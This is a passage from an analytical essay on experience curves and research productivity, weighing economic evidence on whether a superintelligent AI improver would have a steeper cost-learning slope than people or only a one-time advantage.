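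A machine that rejects bad recipes without testing them gets a steeper slope only if its screening keeps pace with the number of combinations and people's screening does not. The recipes model cannot represent this difference because it assumes that human researchers already keep pace.

Kortum built his model to fit the trends in patents and research, so the fit is not independent evidence for it.

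### More to learn in each generation

Benjamin Jones, a different economist, points out in *The Burden of Knowledge and the Death of the Renaissance Man* (2009) that everyone is born without knowledge of their field. As knowledge accumulates, new researchers must study for longer or master a narrower part of it. Longer study leaves less of a career for research, and narrower experts need more colleagues because no one of them knows everything an invention requires. Each researcher would then produce fewer ideas even if good ones were as plentiful as ever.

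Jones tested this with American patents and data on the inventors' ages. Inventors' age at their first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade. Inventors also became about 6% less likely per decade to switch fields between patents, a sign of specialisation, and the number of inventors per patent grew by about 17% per decade. As his theory predicts, specialisation and teamwork were greater in fields with more prior knowledge to master. In *Age and Great Invention* (2010), he found that the age at which Nobel laureates and other famous innovators began to produce major ideas rose by about eight years over the twentieth century.

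These trends are too small to explain the whole decline in research productivity. If a patent represents the same amount of progress as before but takes 17% more inventors each decade, output per inventor falls by about 1.6% a year. If inventors spend perhaps 30 years doing research, starting 0.6 years later each decade lowers their output by another 0.2% a year. Together, these effects account for about a third of the 5% annual decline in research productivity across the whole economy. That share may be too high, since cheaper communication also encourages teamwork and larger teams may produce more valuable patents. But narrow expertise could also reduce the quality of ideas without making teams larger. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, note that Jones uses a model to connect the trends to economic growth and does not measure their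 effect on output.

Of the causes in this debate, an AI would most easily avoid the burden of knowledge. Each human generation must learn a field from the beginning, but an AI that has learned it once can pass everything on to its copies. A single system can also know many fields, so its developers don't have to divide the knowledge among specialists who must then coordinate. Coordination took up most of the teams' time in Grogan and de Weck's experiments.

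An AI would avoid the burden of acquiring knowledge, but not necessarily the burden of using it. If a new engine design has to satisfy twice as many known constraints as the last one, the AI still has to check them all. This extra checking falls under the rising-work explanation.

The theory by itself also doesn't imply an exponential decline. Suppose that each improvement step adds three months of study to a 40-year career. The first step takes less than 1% of the time available for research, and after 80 steps half the time is left. Productivity falls linearly, so the percentage decline grows with each step, until nobody has time for research. For an exponential decline, the knowledge that an invention needs would have to grow by something like a fixed percentage with each step. If each person can master only a fixed amount, teams would then have to grow exponentially. Team sizes in Jones's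 data did grow at a roughly steady percentage rate, but per decade rather than per improvement step. Nobody has measured how fast the necessary knowledge grows for a product such as a robot.

If the burden accounted for a third of the slowdown in a product with a 20% learning rate, and grew with each step, an improver without it would have a learning rate of about 28%. The experience curve would be noticeably steeper, but the rate would still be well below the 36% in the half-and-half case.

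### A larger and less selective workforce

Ekerdt and Wu propose a different change in the researchers, a fall in their average ability as their number grew. The number of researchers in the United States grew sixfold between 1960 and 2017, and their share of the labour force rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. If the most able people were already doing research, the people who joined them must have been less able on average.

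Research ability is hard to observe, so Ekerdt and Wu infer it from earnings. In surveys that followed the same graduates over several years, people who left research earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that researchers on the borderline between research and other work are less able than the average researcher. Graduates who moved into research had earned more than those who stayed in other work, so people on the borderline seem to be better than average at other work. Earnings among graduates also became more unequal as more people went to college, which would happen if the additional graduates were less able than those who would have gone anyway.

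They use these patterns in a model to estimate that researchers' average ability fell by 49%. Almost all of the fall comes from the expansion of college education. Among graduates, research became slightly more selective, because researchers' share of all graduates declined. With average ability down by about half, a sixfold increase in researchers amounts to only a threefold increase in research.

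This lowers the estimate of how fast ideas get harder to find. Without the correction, Ekerdt and Wu's data imply that cumulative research must double 1.8 times to double productivity. With it, their model predicts 1.85 times as much long-run growth, which means that productivity doubles with about one doubling of research. In the model of steps, human decline would then make up a little under half of a + h, close to the half-and-half case.

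But this decline depends on the share of the population that does research, not on how complex the technology is. It stops when that share stops rising, and average ability would recover if the share fell. Ekerdt and Wu therefore call the effect transitional, so a forecast should not treat it as a permanent difference in slope.

Adding copies of an AI would not lower their average ability, because the millionth copy is as able as the first. Between 1960 and 2017, an AI of fixed ability would have doubled its advantage over the average human researcher, only because the human average fell. Once the human workforce stopped expanding, that advantage would have stayed constant, so the gain would have been a one-time one.

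The 49% figure depends heavily on the model. Earnings inequality rose among many kinds of workers in these decades, for reasons that may have nothing to do with who went to college. But more direct evidence points the same way. Ekerdt and Wu cite a study of Denmark which found that the average IQ of new doctoral students dropped substantially after a policy expanded doctoral enrolment. The appendix to a later version of their paper, *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2026), compares two groups of Americans who took the same military aptitude test, one surveyed from 1979 and the other from 1997. Scores among future scientists and engineers were lower and more spread out in the later group, but scores among other workers did not change in this way.

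The appendix also follows inventors through their first ten years of patenting. After adjusting for the year of each patent, those who began in the 2010s received about 43% fewer citations than those who began in the 1980s. Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge that the burden of knowledge could produce the same result, since inventors with more to learn might gain less from their early years of experience. Forecasts depend on which explanation is right, because a decline due to the burden of knowledge could continue with every improvement step, while one due to recruitment would end.

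Researchers can also become less productive because they lack equipment. Fort and colleagues mention recent work by Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, and by Ekerdt, in which research needs both people and capital such as laboratories and instruments. If one grows more slowly, adding more of the other helps less and less. A shortage of equipment would limit AI researchers more than human ones, because a developer can copy a program much faster than anyone can build laboratories for the copies to use.

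### Whether ideas have become harder to find at all

In all of these accounts, research has become less productive, but Fort and colleagues dispute this. Research produces ideas, and ideas produce growth. Bloom and colleagues use the usual ratio of growth to research and attribute its whole decline to research producing fewer ideas for the same effort. Regulation, weaker competition or a slower spread of ideas between firms could also reduce growth, even if inventors were as productive as ever.

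To examine the stages separately, Fort and colleagues matched American patents from 1977 onwards to census records of almost all private-sector firms. They counted patents, citations by other firms, and "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose by about half. Citations and breakthroughs per dollar also ended higher than they began. Among publicly traded companies, which many earlier studies relied on, patents per dollar fell but the other two measures rose.

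In the same study, doubling an individual firm's research spending was associated with about 20% more patents in the late 1970s and about 39% more by the 2010s. After adjusting for research spending, the average number of patents per firm clearly declined in only 2 of 18 sets of estimates.

The second stage did not weaken either. Between 1977 and 1982, sales per worker grew 1.2 percentage points faster at firms whose stock of patents grew 10 points faster. By 2012–2017, the difference was 3.7 points. But from the 1990s onwards, the part of firms' growth unconnected to their own patents declined. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may now benefit less from one another's ideas, perhaps because large firms have become better at stopping rivals from using theirs.

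These findings are hard to reconcile with Kortum's model. Research spending roughly tripled over the period, so under the model patents per dollar should have fallen to about a third, but they rose by half. The model can still hold only if patents now represent something different, for example because firms seek them for smaller advances. Fort and colleagues' measures of quality, and the stronger link to sales, make this less likely.

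The findings are much weaker evidence against rising work per percentage step. Rewritten in terms of new ideas, the equation that Bloom and colleagues use is

new ideas per unit of research = α × A^(1−β)

where A is now the stock of ideas. If β is 0.5, new ideas per researcher rise as the stock grows, but the percentage growth per researcher still falls, as A^(−0.5). Rising patents per dollar are therefore evidence against a β above 1, not against every positive β. With research spending up threefold, the growth rate of the patent stock would also have had to triple for percentage growth per dollar to stay constant. Fort and colleagues report that this growth rate rose, with large swings, and they caution that more patents per dollar need not mean faster growth in ideas.

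Evidence about a whole economy also may not apply to a single product. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73% in the 1970s to 12% in the 2010s, while the share held by information firms, which include software companies, rose to 37%. Ideas may have become harder to find in established industries while inventors moved to newer ones with more left to find. Fort and colleagues see a similar pattern in the computer and internet boom of the 1980s and 1990s, when breakthroughs surged and then declined as the field matured. An experience curve tracks one product, so inventors' moves to newer fields don't offset a decline in that product's own field unless an idea from outside transforms the product. For robots or solar panels, the results of Bloom and colleagues for single technologies are therefore more relevant than a patent count for the whole economy.

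Other writers also reject the view that ideas are getting harder to find. Ando, Bessen and Wang do so in *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), a paper on how research spending affects firms' productivity. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may instead have become harder to sell. The Economic Innovation Group, a think tank where Goldschlag works, considers what this would mean for AI in *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*. If Bloom and colleagues are right, growth needs more and better researchers, which AI could supply. But if the obstacle is in turning ideas into growth, many AI researchers might produce many inventions with little effect on the economy.

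With β at 3, a tenfold increase in researchers would raise growth tenfold at first, but the effect would fade unless their number kept growing, because each time productivity doubles, the same percentage improvement takes eight times as much work. Trouble selling an invention matters less for an experience curve than for economic growth, because a factory that adopts its own improvements can make cheaper robots even if its rivals never learn how.

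## Whether a smarter improver gains once, learns on a steeper slope or reaches a lower plateau

If a superintelligence always learns ten times as much per unit as people do, its experience curve has the same slope as theirs. The replier under Forethought's essay is right about this, but assumes that the multiple never changes, which is doubtful.

The replier defended that assumption by asking why anyone would expect the ratio of what the superintelligence learns per unit to what people learn per unit to keep growing. If the superintelligence had a steeper slope, that ratio would have to rise from 10 at first to more than 1,000.

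### The growing ratio

The ratio would grow quickly. To cut cost tenfold, people with an exponent of 0.32 must multiply their cumulative production by about 1,280, while a machine with an exponent of 0.64 needs a factor of only about 36. Each tenfold fall in cost therefore multiplies the ratio by 1,280/36, which is also about 36. The table gives the number of units each improver needs to reach a given cost.

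| Cost relative to the first human-made unit | People | Machine with ten times the learning and the same slope | Machine with twice the exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1,280 | 128 | 36 |
| 1/100 | 1.6 million | 160,000 | 1,280 |
| 1/1,000 | 2.1 billion | 210 million | 46,000 |

Cost has to fall about twentyfold for the ratio to rise from 10 to 1,000. Solar panels became nearly 280 times cheaper between 1976 and 2019, so the cost of a real product can fall by much more than that.

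These ratios compare the two improvers at the same cost. At the same number of units, the difference is much smaller. Each further 1% of production lowers people's cost by about 0.32% and the machine's by about 0.64%, which is always twice the reduction. The ratios become extreme because people reach a given cost much later, when one more unit adds very little to their total production. A ratio above 1,000 is therefore not enough reason to reject a steeper slope, though the steeper slope still needs a cause.

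Declining human productivity would increase the superintelligence's advantage over people even if the superintelligence didn't improve. If harder improvements and declining productivity contribute equally to the experience curve, a tenfold fall in cost takes a little over ten improvement steps, over which human output per hour falls by a factor of 36.

Research on AI agents suggests how people might get worse at this rate. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) considers tasks with many steps, where failing any step ends the attempt, so the chance of success falls exponentially with the length of the task. Suppose that a design works only if every decision in it is right, and that a person gets each decision right 95% of the time and a machine 99%. With ten decisions, the machine is 1.5 times as likely as the person to succeed at the first attempt. With a hundred,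 it is 62 times as likely, although neither's accuracy per decision has changed. If each 20% cut in cost added about eight such decisions, the ratio would grow as fast as it does in the half-and-half case.

Real engineers test parts separately, so one mistake rarely ruins a whole attempt. Ord also no longer assumes that the risk per step is constant. If the risk fell as a task went on, the ratio would grow more slowly, but Zhao proved that the curves that changed Ord's mind can't show whether it does fall.

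Some laboratories have measured a similar ratio. In a self-driving lab, an algorithm chooses each experiment and machines carry it out. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected 33 estimates of how many times more experiments a reference strategy, usually random sampling, needs to match such an algorithm. The median was 6 and the range was 1.3 to 100. The ratio tended to be larger in problems with more quantities to adjust, as a steeper slope would require if products also become more complicated as they improve. However, this trend comes from comparing different materials problems, not from following one product over time. Random sampling is also a poor substitute for an engineer's choices. When the comparison was with human experts choosing a single temperature, the ratio was only 1.3.

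### Children, bridges, poison and firewood

The commenter answered the replier's question with cases in which the ratio seems extreme already.

Suppose that wealthy parents pay a group of ten-year-olds to build robots. If the children simply learned a tenth as much per robot, then at a million robots a year they would match the quality and price that Tesla achieved at 100,000. The commenter doubted this, and the replier partly agreed. The children might never make a robot that works, or might stop learning from experience while the price was still very high. This would be a plateau, a cost that further production no longer lowers.

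In practice, a plateau is hard to distinguish from a very shallow slope. With an exponent of 0.05, cost halves only after 20 doublings of production, a millionfold increase, and no group of children would produce that much. Either way, the gap between two improvers is not always a constant multiple. The example of children is weaker evidence about adults and superintelligence, because children lack the mathematics and physics that engineering depends on, and adults may already have passed the thresholds that matter, as the long experience curve for solar panels suggests.

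The rope bridge has to cross a chasm and carry perhaps a hundred men. Modern engineers know the physics and can measure precisely, so they could build it at the first attempt. The commenter guessed that earlier builders would have needed about a thousand attempts that broke or used too much rope. That number is invented, but the ratio of earlier builders' attempts to modern engineers' probably rises with difficulty, since almost anyone can lay a log across a stream. However, modern engineers have the advantage of better knowledge, not greater intelligence, and other people can learn that knowledge once somebody has discovered it. The bridge is therefore a clear example of a large one-time gain, but only weak evidence of a steeper slope.

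Even with that knowledge, engineers do not always succeed at the first attempt. In American Scientist (2004), the engineer Henry Petroski describes the collapse of bridges over the River Dee in 1847, the Tay in 1879, the St. Lawrence in 1907, the Tacoma Narrows in 1940 and Milford Haven in 1970. Several of them fell after engineers extended a proven design until an effect they had ignored brought the bridge down. London's Millennium Bridge had to close three days after it opened in June 2000 because it swayed too much. Its designers had powerful computers but had not allowed for the sideways force of people walking, and pedestrians made the swaying worse by falling into step with it.

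Designers who rely on physics get the right answer at the first attempt only if they have thought of every effect that matters. Engineers who went beyond the range of earlier designs again had to learn from what went wrong. Petroski chose famous failures, so his list doesn't show how often new bridges fail. But it fits a large gain followed by ordinary learning better than it fits an advantage that keeps growing.

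The commenter's third case is a poisonous food. Modern scientists can detect the poison and add a step to the recipe, while traditional cultures might take thousands of years to stumble on a similar solution. Cassava, a root that can release cyanide, is a real example. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* recounts Henrich's research on communities that have passed down ways of preparing it for generations without knowing why the steps work.

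In six villages in the Democratic Republic of Congo, people soaked cassava for about two days and then dried it, but the flour still contained 19 to 41 parts per million of cyanide. Of the 4,588 villagers, 144 had konzo, an irreversible paralysis of the legs. Banea, Bradbury and colleagues (2015, *Konzo prevention in six villages in the DRC*) taught women to wet the flour, spread it thinly and leave it in the sun for two hours so that the cyanide escaped as gas. The cyanide level fell to about 10 parts per million, the World Health Organization's limit, and no new cases of konzo appeared during the nine-month programme.

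Once the poison is gone, nobody can make the food any less poisonous. If people relying on tradition eventually find an equally good method, then knowing chemistry only lets people reach it much sooner, which is a one-time gain. The advantage can recur if conditions change. *Shared intentionality* argues that people often need to know why a technique works before they can adapt it to new materials or surroundings. Engineers who redesign a product every few years face new conditions each time, so an improver who understands causes would gain again with each redesign. The slope would become steeper only if that advantage grew from one redesign to the next.

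Experimental results differ on how much understanding helps people improve a technology. *Negative observational learning might play a limited role* cites one experiment in which people improved a technology without understanding it, and another with the same set-up in which understanding helped.

The commenter's last case is firewood, whose price they suggested was probably about the same for hundreds of thousands of years, until the industrial revolution and mechanized logging, even though people gathered vastly more of it over time. There are no price records from most of that period, but Nordhaus estimated how much labour people needed for light. According to HumanProgress' *lighting costs near nothing now*, his figure for Paleolithic people is 58 hours of work, mostly gathering wood, for 1,000 lumen-hours, about as much light as a modern bulb gives in an hour. The same amount of light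 still took 5.4 hours of work in 1800, but only 0.00012 hours in 1992, a 45,000-fold fall. In a passage quoted by AIER, an economic research institute, Nordhaus puts the improvement from the open fire to the first oil lamp at 0.0004% a year.

Most of the later fall came from better lamps and new sources of energy, so these figures can't show what happened to the price of firewood, though they do make a very long plateau believable. People ended that plateau without becoming more intelligent, so it came from their methods and tools. Cumulative production may also be a poor measure of experience here, because wood gatherers on different continents, thousands of years apart, could hardly learn from one another.

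Mechanized logging may also have reached a plateau. Nordfjell reports that productivity at the Swedish forest company SCA almost tripled between 1985 and 2010 but showed signs of decline from 2003.

### Repeated one-time gains

The replier took the commenter's examples as evidence for a middle position. People learned the scientific method through long trial and error, and it then let them learn far more from each experiment. A superintelligence might discover more such methods and learn 10,000 times as much per unit as people do. If it discovered them all at once, it would make one massive gain and then return to the human slope, but if it discovered them gradually, its curve would look steeper until the discoveries stopped.

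*Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* (Derex, 2022) describes the history of technology in a similar way. People who refine a technique without using a new natural phenomenon approach a fixed optimum. A chimpanzee can sharpen a wooden spear by biting it, but biting crushes the fibres and limits how sharp the tip can get. A stone flake cuts the fibres cleanly, so the tip can be refined further, until it becomes so thin that it breaks. Hardening the wood with heat then allows another round of refinement. Bicycles improved in the same way. Pedals attached to the front wheel made them faster, and makers enlarged that wheel until riding became dangerous. The chain drive then made large wheels unnecessary.

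Gains like these can change the measured slope. Suppose an improver has an underlying exponent of 0.32, and each time its production grows tenfold, it finds a method that makes all its experience worth ten times as much. Its effective experience then grows a hundredfold for each tenfold increase in production, and its measured exponent is 0.64. If each method only doubles the value of its experience, the measured exponent is about 0.42, a learning rate of 25%. Four of the tenfold gains multiply to the replier's ratio of 10,000. If the improver then finds no more methods, its measured exponent returns to 0.32.

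Cost data from the first 10,000-fold increase in production can't distinguish this improver from one with a permanently steeper slope, because their costs diverge only later. Forethought roughly estimates that the Earth could support a billion times as many humanoid robots as people have made so far. Over a billionfold increase in production, the human curve would lower cost about 790-fold. An improver with four tenfold gains would lower it 15,000-fold, and one with a permanently doubled exponent would lower it 620,000-fold.

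Human experience curves already include some gains of this kind. Solar panel engineers had much better computers in 2019 than in 1976, and the 20% learning rate includes whatever those computers contributed. A superintelligence would have a steeper curve by this route only if it gained more from new methods, per doubling of production, than people did.

### Limits set by materials and limits set by the improver

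Those three reductions would bring the price of a robot that costs $100,000 today down to about $130, $6.50 and 16 cents. Sixteen cents would hardly pay for the metal, so unless materials and energy also became far cheaper, their cost would end the decline well before the price fell that low, however good the improver was.

This has already happened to coal-fired electricity. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) reconstructs its cost in the United States from 1882 to 2006. The cost fell 90% between 1902 and 1970, then rose 57% by 2006. More than half of the fall came from higher efficiency, the share of the coal's energy that a plant turns into electricity. Efficiency rose from less than 3% in the earliest plants to an average of 32–34% around 1960, then stopped rising.

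Another tenfold improvement in efficiency is impossible, because no plant can convert more than 100% of the energy in coal to electricity. The practical limit is much lower. The steam cycle in a typical modern plant allows about 46%, and losses in the boiler, turbine and other equipment reduce that by almost a third. Raising the average efficiency from 33% to 43% would cut fuel costs by only 23%. The price of coal rose and fell over 130 years without a clear trend. McNerney and colleagues conclude that this price sets a "fluctuating floor" under the cost of coal-fired electricity, even if the plants become cheaper to build.

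Almost all of the rise after 1970 came from the cost of building and financing plants. New laws required pollution controls, construction took longer and plants became smaller, but McNerney and colleagues consider the rise only partly understood. The rise doesn't have to mean that engineers forgot anything, because a plant that removes sulfur from its smoke is a different product from one that doesn't. Ford's later cars were likewise better and more expensive than the Model T.

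When everyone faces the same cost floor, a better improver gains less from its ability, and near the floor even an enormous advantage in learning may save very little money. Suppose that materials make up 10% of a product's initial cost and never get cheaper, while the other 90% follows an experience curve. After 1,280 units, people with an exponent of 0.32 have lowered the total to 19% of its initial level, and a machine with an exponent of 0.64 has lowered it to about 11%. Without the floor, the figures would be 10% and 1%. The floor therefore shrinks the machine's cost advantage from tenfold to less than twofold. It doesn't reduce the machine's advantage in learning per unit, because people would need 1.6 million units to match the machine's cost with or without the floor.

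A superintelligence would face the same laws of thermodynamics, but it wouldn't have to burn coal. Solar panels need no fuel, so the price of coal doesn't limit how cheap their electricity can get. In Derex's terms, an improver can escape a limit by using a different natural phenomenon, and a more intelligent improver might find that phenomenon sooner. The new technology will have its own limits, but they may allow much lower costs.

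Other plateaus depend on who is doing the improving or on which improvements are worth making. While the average efficiency of American coal plants stood still, plants in Europe and Japan continued to improve, and some American plants had reached 40% in the 1960s. The American average was therefore below what was physically possible. McNerney and colleagues think it was probably the best compromise between the cost of fuel and the cost of building more efficient plants, so the plateau need not reflect a lack of ability.

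A chemistry experiment is a clearer case of a limit set by the improver. In a study that Adesiji and colleagues review, 50 expert chemists and an algorithm tried to raise the yield of the same reaction, a problem with ten dimensions. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, but by the fifteenth the algorithm had overtaken them on average. Within 50 experiments it found the best conditions in the data, which none of the chemists found. The better result was physically possible, since other researchers had already measured it. A constant multiple doesn't explain the difference either, because the same side would have stayed ahead throughout.

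The experiment used a fixed set of possible results, so it was far simpler than improving a robot factory. Even random sampling eventually catches up in such a limited search, because the order of experiments stops mattering once someone has tried nearly everything.

The replier expected the curve for a particular technology to flatten near its limits, after which research would lead to the next technology. If research kept supplying new technologies, the combined curve would flatten only near the ultimate limits of technology or the limits of what people are intelligent enough to design. Nobody knows which limit is closer for robots. If people would reach their own limit first, a superintelligence could gain an extreme advantage without a steeper slope, because its curve would continue after theirs had flattened.

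A human plateau would also be a problem for Forethought's forecast. According to a reply in the comments, the essay assumes abundant AI labour "on the level of top humans but nothing stronger". AI at that level might plateau where people do, and the forecast would then need superintelligence just to continue along the human curve.

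## Whether better improvers have had steeper curves

Firms, countries and machines of very different skill have worked on the same kinds of problems, so their records could show whether the more skilled ones had steeper curves or only lower costs throughout. But few of the researchers who compared them were asking that question, and a difference in measured slope can also come from a head start, forgetting or how a researcher sets up the equation.

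### Firms and industries

Measured learning rates vary widely. Dutton and Thomas (1984), in *Treating Progress Functions as a Managerial Opportunity*, drew on more than 200 studies of how firms' costs change with output. Lapré (2011), in *Inside the Learning Curve*, reports the spread they found in a sample of over 100 studies. After production doubled, cost ranged from 55% to 108% of its previous level, so learning rates ranged from 45% to minus 8%. If those rates lasted for ten doublings, the fastest-improving product's cost would fall to 0.25% of its initial level, while the slowest's would more than double.

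Much of this spread reflects what the firms were making. *Industry learning environments and the heterogeneity of firm performance* (Balasubramanian and Lieberman, 2010) found that learning rates in American manufacturing plants differed considerably between industries and were higher in industries that spent more on research, advertising and capital. Lieberman (1984) had already linked the slopes for 37 chemical products to research spending and capital. These results compare products and budgets, and an industry with a large research budget doesn't necessarily employ more able people.

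In an earlier version of Balasubramanian and Lieberman's study, firms' profitability varied more in industries with faster learning. This could be because better firms have steeper curves, or because they made a one-time gain and have the same slope as their rivals. As Jovanovic (1995) points out, differences between learners are potentially larger wherever the learning curve is steep. Suppose a one-time gain gives one firm the equivalent of ten times its rival's experience, and both have the same slope. Its costs are then 30% lower than the rival's if the learning rate is 10%, and 69% lower if it is 30%.

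Organisations that make similar things also differ in how much they learn from experience. Argote and Epple (1990) write in *Learning Curves in Manufacturing* that some become remarkably more productive with experience and others learn little or nothing. The reasons they list include knowledge transferred from other products and organisations, staff turnover, forgetting and economies of scale, none of which requires a difference in ability.

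Transferred knowledge can make the better firm look like the slower learner. For example, two firms might both have an exponent of 0.32, but one starts with no experience and the other with knowledge worth 900 units of experience. As each goes from its hundredth unit to its two-hundredth, the newcomer's cost falls by 20%. The other firm's effective experience rises only from 1,000 to 1,100, so its cost falls by 3%, although at the hundredth unit its cost was already less than half the newcomer's. A superintelligence that had absorbed the records of human production would also have a flat curve at first if someone plotted its costs against its own output. *New Plant Venture Performance Differences Among Incumbent, Diversifying, and Entrepreneurial Firms* (Balasubramanian, 2011) proposes that earlier experience also affects how well a firm learns once its new plant is running, which would be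 a difference in learning as well as a head start.

Forgetting makes the curve flatter, at least when output is steady. Suppose a plant makes 100 units a year and loses half of its accumulated knowledge each year. After eight years it has made 800 units but retains the knowledge from the equivalent of about 199. Its cost has fallen by 20% since the end of the first year and will hardly fall any further. If it had forgotten nothing, the three doublings in its total output would have cut its cost by 49%.

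The result changes if output doubles every year. Most of the experience is then recent, so the forgetful plant always retains about two thirds of it. A plant with perfect memory would have costs only 12% lower, and its curve would have the same slope. An AI system that never forgot could therefore have a steeper curve than people in a stable industry, but could get only a one-time cost reduction if output grew exponentially, as Forethought forecasts for robots.

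### Better-paid workers

*Learning by Doing and Plant Characteristics* (Jarmin, 1996) comes close to comparing improvers of different ability within an industry. Jarmin used census records on 5,992 plants that entered the American instruments industry after 1972. He estimated how much value added per worker rose with each doubling of a plant's cumulative output, allowing this figure to vary with plant characteristics. He measured workers' quality by their pay relative to the rest of the industry.

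| Plants ranked by | Lowest quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay of production workers | 14% | 15% | 18% | 18% |
| Pay of other workers | 14% | 15% | 20% | 20% |
| Share of workers outside production | 16% | 16% | 15% | 14% |
| Research intensity of the parent firm | 14% | 15% | 20% | 14% |

Plants that paid more had steeper curves. In a smaller sample, for which Jarmin also had figures on research spending, the learning rate rose from 13% in the quarter of plants with the lowest production pay to 23% in the quarter with the highest. Research intensity made no significant difference, though it did in Lieberman's chemical data. Plants with a larger share of staff outside production, which Jarmin treats as a rough sign of a more skilled workforce, seemed to learn slightly less from their own output, but the pattern was statistically weak.

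If the difference between the best- and worst-paid quarters in the table persisted, the best-paid plants would gain 40% on the worst-paid over ten doublings and about 100% over twenty. We would expect such a gap if better improvers had steeper slopes. But Jarmin's equation has no separate starting level for each pay group, so if well-paid workers were more productive by a constant percentage, part of that advantage could appear as a steeper slope. Higher productivity may also raise pay, since a plant that improves quickly can afford higher wages.

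Jarmin tried to remove fixed differences between plants by looking only at changes within each one. When he used changes from one observation to the next, the overall learning effect was negative, so plants seemed to get less productive with experience. When he used changes over three periods, it was no longer negative. He suspects that errors in the data, which affect short-term changes more, distorted these estimates. The result for pay is suggestive, but it rests on comparisons between plants that differ in many other ways. The gap between a well-paid and a badly paid instrument maker is also tiny compared with the gap between people and a superintelligence, so even a firm result would have to be extrapolated a long way.

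Other studies explain differences in slope by how an organisation works. Lapré describes research by Pisano and colleagues on 16 hospitals that adopted a less invasive form of heart surgery and learned at significantly different rates. The researchers examined two hospitals closely and found differences in how stable the surgical teams were, how they reviewed operations afterwards and how the surgeons coached their colleagues. Lapré also reviews a study in which nurses dealt with 120 problems on their wards and ignored the possible root causes of 92% of them. They fixed each problem well enough to carry on, which left them no better prepared for the next. Hospitals could presumably learn much faster from such problems without hiring cleverer nurses.

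Lapré's own research in a factory that made cord for tyres is more direct evidence of what superior reasoning can do. He and his colleagues classified 62 quality-improvement projects by whether they explained why a problem occurred and whether they produced a tested way of fixing it. Projects that did both made waste fall faster, while those that produced an explanation without a tested fix made it fall more slowly. Experts in the firm's central research department had proposed many of these untested theories, which were not developed enough for a working factory. A superintelligence might have much better theories, and might test them in simulation first, but the study gives reason to doubt that more understanding always makes production improve faster.

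### Countries

Comparisons between countries give mixed results. Jarmin summarises two studies from the early 1990s. Lester and McCabe found that French nuclear plants learned faster than American ones, and credited France's single state-run operator and standardised reactors. Irwin and Klenow found that Japanese semiconductor firms learned no faster than American firms.

In November 2026, Baumgärtner and Farmer published a much larger comparison, *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, for which they collected cost data on solar and wind power from dozens of countries. Most countries buy their solar panels on the world market at similar prices, so national differences in investment costs lie mainly in the rest of the installation, which includes other equipment, labour and permits. Baumgärtner and Farmer used data from 42 countries to test whether each country needed its own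 learning exponent to forecast these remaining costs.

Researchers fitted four models to five years of data at a time and compared the forecasts with later costs. In the first model, each country learned from its own installations, with its own exponent. The second was the same except that all countries shared one exponent. The third assumed that costs fell by the same percentage each year in every country, and the fourth let all countries learn from the world's installations. The model with separate exponents made clearly larger errors than the other three, which performed about equally well.

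The difference in errors is significant beyond the 99% level in standard tests, but these tests treat the countries as independent. National costs move together so closely that the 42 series contain only about as much independent information as five series would. Five years is also a short period for estimating an exponent, and Baumgärtner and Farmer expect the disadvantage of separate exponents to shrink or reverse with longer records.

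They therefore calculated how much data a country needs before its own exponent improves the forecast. A separate exponent captures real differences between countries, but it also captures noise. The benefit outweighs the cost when

number of yearly observations > variance of the noise / variance of the exponents

The noise in national costs had a standard deviation of about 0.42 on a logarithmic scale, and the exponents had a standard deviation of about 0.11, which gives a threshold of 15 observations. About half of the countries had too few observations. In each of the others, the 90% confidence interval for the country's own exponent included the shared exponent.

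This doesn't prove that the exponents are equal. A spread of 0.11 would matter a great deal if it were real and lasting. Two countries whose exponents were one standard deviation above and below the average, with equal growth in installations, would see their costs move apart by a factor of about 4.5 over ten doublings. The costs have converged instead. A country's deviation from the world average shrinks by about 15% a year, so half of it disappears in a little over four years. (The spread between countries has also narrowed, although some of this may result from using a single world price for panels in the calculation.)

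Baumgärtner and Farmer attribute the convergence to countries learning from one another. When they estimated the effects together, doubling a country's own solar capacity lowered these costs by about 11%, and doubling the world's capacity lowered them by about 12%. An installer in one country can copy a better mounting frame from another, so a country of unusually good improvers would find it hard to stay ahead. Its slope might look ordinary because everyone else had adopted its methods. People might also be able to copy a superintelligence's improvements, but not necessarily its way of finding them.

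Chinese and Western wind turbines cost about the same in the early 2000s, and Chinese ones now cost roughly a third as much. Chinese makers may have had a steeper learning curve, but they also expanded production faster, and a one-time advantage such as cheaper labour or materials could have contributed. Baumgärtner and Farmer had only two short data series, so they could not tell whether separate learning curves would forecast costs better than a shared one.

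The other costs of a wind farm have hardly changed in almost three decades, and neither national nor world experience has a clear effect on them. Baumgärtner and Farmer suggest that turbines have become harder to install as they have grown larger. If so, installers may have improved considerably without costs falling.

### Learning from failed attempts

Some people fail repeatedly without getting better, while others who began at the same level improve with every attempt. In *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (2019), Yin, Wang and colleagues built a model in which this difference depends on how many past attempts a person draws on.

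An attempt, such as a grant application, has many components, and each component has a score x between 0 and 1. For every new attempt, the person either reuses the best version of a component from the last k attempts or writes a new one, whose score is random. The better the best remembered version, x*, the less likely the person is to replace it:

chance of writing a new version = (1 − x*)^α

Writing takes time, but reusing past attempts does not. Someone who draws on none of their past attempts never improves, while someone who draws on all of them gets both better and faster, following a power law like an experience curve.

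The slope doesn't rise gradually with k but stays at zero until k passes 1/α, because a person with a short memory loses good versions faster than new ones turn up. If α is 0.5, for example, the threshold is two attempts. A component with a score of 0.99 then has a 0.01^0.5, or one in ten, chance of being replaced in any one attempt, while a new version at least that good turns up once in 100 tries.

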